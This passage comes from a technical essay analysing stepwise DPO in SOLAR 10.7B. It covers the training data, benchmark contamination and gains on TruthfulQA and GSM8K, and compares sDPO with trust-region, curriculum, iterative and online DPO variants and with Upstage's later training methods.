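The discrepancy matters because the evidence for sDPO depends on comparing models trained on the same data. If the sDPO model never saw OpenOrca, or saw mathematics pairs that the plain DPO model did not, then the 1.64-point gain doesn't measure the effect of the method alone. The mathematics pairs are an unlikely cause of the gain, since adding them lowered H4 from 74.52 (DPO v1) to 74.37 (DPO v2), but the effect of OpenOrca is harder to rule out.

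DPO v1 started from a weaker SFT model and, as described, trained only on Ultrafeedback Clean. It still scored slightly higher than sDPO, and 1.85 points higher than plain DPO trained on both datasets. If DPO v1 was a single ordinary DPO run, judging by its name and data, then leaving out OpenOrca was enough to get the whole benefit without stages or a newer reference model. The plain DPO score of 72.67 would then be low because OpenOrca was mixed in, or because of another difference in the setup.

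Alternatively, all three DPO models may have gone through an earlier stage of training on Orca pairs, which the model comparisons leave out. DPO v1 would then be an sDPO model too, and its high score would not be evidence against the method. Kim, Park and colleagues write that they used sDPO for their preference training, and their overall list of preference data includes 12,900 Orca pairs that none of their model comparisons mention. But under this reading, the sDPO paper would have left the mathematics pairs out of its description of DPO v3. Neither paper reconciles the two accounts.

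The SOLAR paper also gives a rough idea of how sensitive H4 is to training settings. To prepare models for the final merge, Upstage repeated the DPO v2 and DPO v3 setups with slightly different hyperparameters. H4 fell by 0.79 points for DPO v2 and rose by 0.34 for DPO v3. Because the changes were deliberate, these shifts don't measure random variation. Still, the reported advantage of sDPO is only about twice the larger shift, and the sDPO paper doesn't describe a separate search for the best plain DPO settings.

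The last column of the table shows a drop on GSM8K, a benchmark that H4 leaves out. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and the model has to write out its answers. The score fell from 66.57 for SFT v3+v4 to 62.32 for DPO v3, even though the listed training data included mathematics pairs. With GSM8K and Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, the average gain over the SFT model shrinks from 4.80 points on H4 to 2.47 on all six benchmarks. The sDPO paper doesn't report a GSM8K score for the plain DPO model, so it's unclear whether sDPO loses more or less than plain DPO. DPO v1 lost 5.31 points, which suggests that the loss comes with this kind of preference data and isn't specific to training in stages.

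### Could the models have seen the TruthfulQA questions?

Most of the H4 gain comes from TruthfulQA, so it matters whether the training data included prompts from that benchmark. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Camels in a Changing Climate* that the original UltraFeedback dataset did, and they left TruthfulQA out when comparing models trained on that dataset. The *UltraFeedback* paper (2023) reports checking for overlap with only three test sets and removing 48 samples, and it advises users to check the data against their own benchmarks.

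Upstage used a later release from the Allen Institute for AI, which the model card lists as "ultrafeedback_binarized_cleaned". The name suggests that the Allen Institute removed the TruthfulQA prompts. Hugging Face user YodelJudo also refers to this release as a clean alternative in a forum question, *TruthfulQA contamination*, but this is weak evidence. Ivison and colleagues (2024) state explicitly that a different cleaned release, by the company Argilla, does not contain the TruthfulQA prompts.

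That study also gives a reason to think that leaked prompts did not cause the gain. Training on the Argilla release, which excludes the test questions, raised the score from 56.6 to 69.3, so DPO can greatly raise truthfulness scores without them. When Ivison and colleagues instead trained only on the 811 UltraFeedback pairs with TruthfulQA prompts, the score fell slightly, to 55.7. However, they scored answers that the model wrote itself, while H4 uses the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

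The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had a flaw that could have inflated scores. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* corrected it and found that models performed very similarly on the old and new versions, so the flaw probably had little effect on the sDPO result.

Upstage tested SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct for benchmark contamination. A value above 0.9 means that a model has probably trained on the benchmark. The model scored 0.06 for ARC, 0.15 for MMLU, 0.28 for TruthfulQA and 0.70 for GSM8K. Kim, Park and colleagues suggest that the GSM8K value is higher because the math training data resemble the test. The tool didn't support HellaSwag or Winogrande. Upstage also removed tasks related to ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K and Winogrande from its training data where it could, but its published filter list has no entry for TruthfulQA. The test covered the merged Instruct model, and Upstage published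 no such results for the separate DPO and sDPO models.

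## How stepwise DPO differs from iterative and online DPO

Several related methods also update the reference model or train in stages, so their results help show what each change contributes. Some also change the answers the model trains on, which matters more. The table sorts the methods by who writes the answers, when a judge compares them, and when the reference changes.

| Method | Who writes the answers | When a judge compares them | When the reference changes |
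|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Usually other models | Before training | Never |
| sDPO | Usually other models | Before training | Between stages |
| TR-DPO | Usually other models | Before training | At every step, or at fixed intervals |
| Iterative DPO | The latest model | Before each round | Often between rounds |
| Online DPO | The current model | During training | Never, or at intervals |

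*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly lists sDPO under offline learning, despite its stages.

### One prompt through sDPO and iterative DPO

Suppose the dataset pairs the prompt "How many legs do three spiders have?" with a chosen answer of 24 and a rejected answer of 18, both written by other models, while M1 usually answers 32.

In the second stage of sDPO, a frozen copy of M1 computes the probabilities of the two stored answers, and training raises the probability of 24 relative to 18. M1 doesn't generate any answers in this process, so the wrong answer it tends to give never appears in the data. Training may still correct that mistake by making 24 more probable. But it can also lower the loss by making 18 less probable, which changes little because M1 rarely gave that answer.

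In iterative DPO, M1 would answer the prompt several times. If one answer is 24 and three are 32, a judge marks the 24 as chosen and one of the others as rejected, and the next round trains on this pair. M2 then answers the prompt again, and the new pairs contain whatever mistakes it still makes. If every sampled answer is 32, however, there is no correct answer to choose, whereas a stored dataset can supply one that the model would never have produced.

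### Refreshing the reference during a run

TR-DPO, short for trust-region DPO, keeps the data fixed and refreshes the reference within a single run. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two ways of doing this. The first blends the weights of the two models after every training step:

new reference weights = alpha × target weights + (1 − alpha) × old reference weights

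The second copies the target model into the reference after a set number of steps. sDPO does this only when it finishes a part of the data, and then starts a new learning-rate schedule.

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, base and Instruct. They fine-tuned the base model on example answers and then trained it on UltraFeedback. For the Instruct model, they made new pairs. The model wrote eight answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and the worst. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

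| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.5 | 3.2 | 24.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, blending | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, copying | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

Updating the reference model added more than nine points on AlpacaEval 2 for the base model but only about three for Instruct. The gain may have been smaller for Instruct because its preference pairs came from the model itself, leaving less room for improvement. But the two setups also started from different models, which may explain some of the difference.

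The DPO scores in the table come from an earlier paper by Meng and colleagues (2024). Gorbatovski and colleagues replicated that paper's setup, but small differences in training or evaluation could account for part of the gap. The alpha of 0.8 was also the best of eight values on AlpacaEval 2 itself. With an alpha of 0.1, the score was 17.2, slightly below DPO. Frequent refreshing was therefore not enough by itself, since the formula puts the reference only about nine steps behind the target at that alpha. An alpha of 0.9, or copying more often than every 16 steps, made training unstable.

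The results on Pythia, an older family of models, were mixed. GPT-4 compared answers from TR-DPO and DPO on 500 test prompts for each combination of three model sizes, two tasks and both kinds of refreshing. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of the twelve comparisons. The best result was 42.4% wins against 32.4% losses, for the 2.8-billion-parameter model in dialogue with blending. The worst was 40.0% against 47.8%, for the 6.9-billion-parameter model in summarization, also with blending. The sampling error on such a gap is about four points, so most of the twelve results are hard to distinguish from a tie.

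One of the Pythia runs resembles two-stage sDPO, except that its data isn't ordered from easy to hard. In dialogue, one pass through the 160,800 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 1,256 steps, so copying the policy to the reference every 1,024 steps updates the reference only once. This model won 42.8% of comparisons and lost 34.6%. With copying every 64 steps, the model won 29.6% and lost 51.0%. A single update may therefore help a little even on unordered data, but too many can make the model much worse.

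### Is refreshing more than a lower beta?

At the exact optimum, refreshing the reference has the same effect as lowering beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether this holds in practice by training Pythia 2.8B with DPO and TR-DPO at several values of beta. They measured each model's KL divergence from the SFT model and had GPT-4 rate each model's answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness.

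Near the SFT model, DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same. Further away, DPO's ratings began to fall while TR-DPO's kept rising to a higher peak. Lowering beta alone did not match that peak. These results show that models can end up equally far from the SFT model and still differ in quality. They don't refute the derivation, which assumes that each stage reaches its optimum.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to probability shifting to answers outside the data. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, which makes other answers more likely. Once margins are large, training can hardly reverse this shift until the reference model is updated, which resets the margins.

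They showed the leak on a tiny network with nine possible answers and a single preference pair. DPO moved probability to the seven answers outside the pair, whereas both forms of TR-DPO reduced the probability of those seven. On Pythia they could not track every possible answer, so they compared a DPO model with TR-DPO models at the same distance from the SFT model. The TR-DPO models gave both the chosen and the rejected answers a higher probability than the DPO model did, which suggests that less probability had leaked to other answers.

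In the mixed-split experiment on SOLAR, by contrast, refreshing the reference did not improve on plain DPO, possibly because it was refreshed only once. The Llama 3 base run had about 478 steps and refreshed the reference every 32 steps, or 14 times in total. If training reached the optimum in every interval, 14 refreshes would be equivalent to dividing beta by 15, whereas one refresh would be equivalent to dividing it by 2.

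The benchmarks also differ. Kim and colleagues tested the mixed-split model only on H4, whereas AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are based on answers that the model writes. Refreshing could improve those scores without raising H4, and an MT-Bench score for the mixed-split model would have helped to check this.

### Ordering pairs within each prompt

Like sDPO, Curri-DPO updates the reference model during training and moves from easy to hard data, but it sorts individual pairs. In *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) build several pairs for each prompt from answers of different quality. Pairs with a large difference in rating count as easy and come first.

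*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) builds on sDPO and describes three preference pairs per prompt, each placed in a different difficulty group. Training uses one group per stage and updates the reference model between stages. The stages can therefore cover the same prompts, which avoids a problem in the SOLAR experiment, where the easy and hard parts were also different datasets.

With Zephyr 7B, Curri-DPO scored 7.43 on MT-Bench, and Pattnaik and colleagues report gains of up to 7.5% over standard DPO. Standard DPO uses one pair per prompt and a fixed reference, so this comparison changes the number of pairs, their order and the reference together. The result supports combining these changes but doesn't show how much the change in reference contributed.

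The benefit of training on easy examples first also depends on how one measures difficulty. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) describes the evidence for easy-to-hard preference training as mixed. It cites an earlier study that found no clear benefit from sorting examples by prompt length or attention score, but its own results favor easy-to-hard order when the difficulty measure is reliable.

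### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO alternates between collecting data and training. In each round, the latest model writes new answers to a set of prompts, a judge turns them into preference pairs, and a DPO run on those pairs produces the next model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues use the model itself as the judge, so each round can change both its answers and how it grades them. This removes the need for a separate judge, but if the model misjudges an answer, training may reinforce the mistake.

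Kim and colleagues describe the work of Yuan and colleagues as complementary to theirs. Yuan and colleagues generate new preference data, whereas sDPO uses existing data differently. A developer could therefore replace the DPO run in each round with sDPO. They would split the round's new pairs into two or more parts and change the reference model between parts as well as between rounds. Kim and colleagues leave this combination to future work.

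The combination has a drawback that sDPO alone doesn't. The model at the start of the round generates all of the round's answers, so by the second part they come from an outdated model. The developer could sample new answers before the second part, but that amounts to using shorter rounds. Splitting a round would therefore be worthwhile mainly when sampling or judging is expensive, or when an easy-to-hard order helps.

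In iterative DPO, the model can write new answers in every round while the original SFT model remains the reference. M-DPO, the multi-turn method in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, can either update the reference each round or keep it fixed.

### Online DPO

Online DPO shortens each round to a single training step. For each batch of prompts, the current model writes several answers, a judge labels one chosen and another rejected, and the model trains on the pair. Both answers come from the current model, so lowering the rejected answer's probability makes one of its current mistakes less likely. Once the model stops making that mistake, the rejected answers in later pairs contain other mistakes.

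In iterative and online DPO, the model has to write answers throughout training, and a judge has to score them. The model can also learn to exploit the judge's flaws. Training on a stored dataset, as sDPO does, requires no new answers or scores, and the labels don't change as the model learns.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how DPO results change when newer versions of the model write the training answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied only how often the model writing the answers received the latest weights. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all of the answers. The answer-writing model received the latest weights at every step in the online runs and every 5, 10 or 100 steps in the semi-online runs.

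They used mathematics and instruction-following tasks. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each pair consisted of a random correct answer and a random incorrect one. For instruction following, they took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A separate reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. The first two columns below give accuracy on mathematics problems, and the other two give results based on GPT-4o's judgments of the answers.

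| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on all four benchmarks, and semi-online DPO came close to online DPO on all but Arena-Hard. In mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating at every step. In instruction following, an interval of 100 steps, or about three passes through the 1,000 prompts, made training unstable. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that compares a group of answers to each prompt, performed about as well as online DPO.

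The instruction-following runs are especially useful for judging sDPO because they all kept the reference fixed. The rise from 39.4 to 62.8 on AlpacaEval 2 therefore came from fresher answers, not a newer reference. With an older GPT-4 model as the judge, the rise was about 30 points. With that same judge, refreshing the reference in TR-DPO added about 3 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The gap is large, though the two gains are not strictly comparable because the training prompts and the sources of the preferences were different.

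Some of the gain from online training may be due to longer answers. Lanchantin and colleagues found that answers grew longer during training because the reward model scored longer answers higher. But they chose their final checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length, so length is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

In mathematics, the semi-online and online runs refreshed both the reference model and the answers, while the offline run kept its reference fixed. The five-point gain on Math500 therefore reflects both changes. Refreshing the reference helped keep training stable. Without it, the online model's answers were more likely to collapse to very short ones, and its reward on held-out problems fell. Short answers were more often correct at the start of training, and the unstable runs shortened answers too much.

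Generating new answers during training also doesn't protect abilities that the training prompts don't cover. Online DPO on WildChat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, a larger drop than SOLAR 10.7B's on GSM8K. Training on math and chat tasks together avoided the loss, and the model scored 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

### What Upstage uses now

Upstage's newer models no longer rely on preference training from a fixed dataset alone. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (January 2026) describes a 102-billion-parameter model trained in two phases after supervised fine-tuning. The first was reinforcement learning on about 200,000 prompts in mathematics, science, code and tool use. The second was iterative DPO to improve writing quality and safety and to reduce faults such as repetition. It covered 38 categories of safety risk and sensitive topics in Korean culture.

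The second phase also included some of the reasoning data from the first, to keep the model from losing its reasoning abilities. Upstage credits the penalty in the DPO loss with helping to preserve them, but how well the penalty does this depends on whether each round updates the reference model. The report doesn't specify whether it does, and its bibliography includes the SOLAR 10.7B paper but not the sDPO paper.

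Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (July 2026) names no DPO stage. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Upstage trained twelve specialist models, including one for human preference and one for safety. It then used on-policy distillation to combine them into a single model with 250 billion parameters. In this last stage, the combined model writes an answer, and the specialist for that kind of prompt supplies its probabilities for every possible next token at each step. Training moves the combined model toward those probabilities. As in online DPO, the model learns from its own current answers, but it learns from the specialist's probabilities instead of a judge's choice between two answers.
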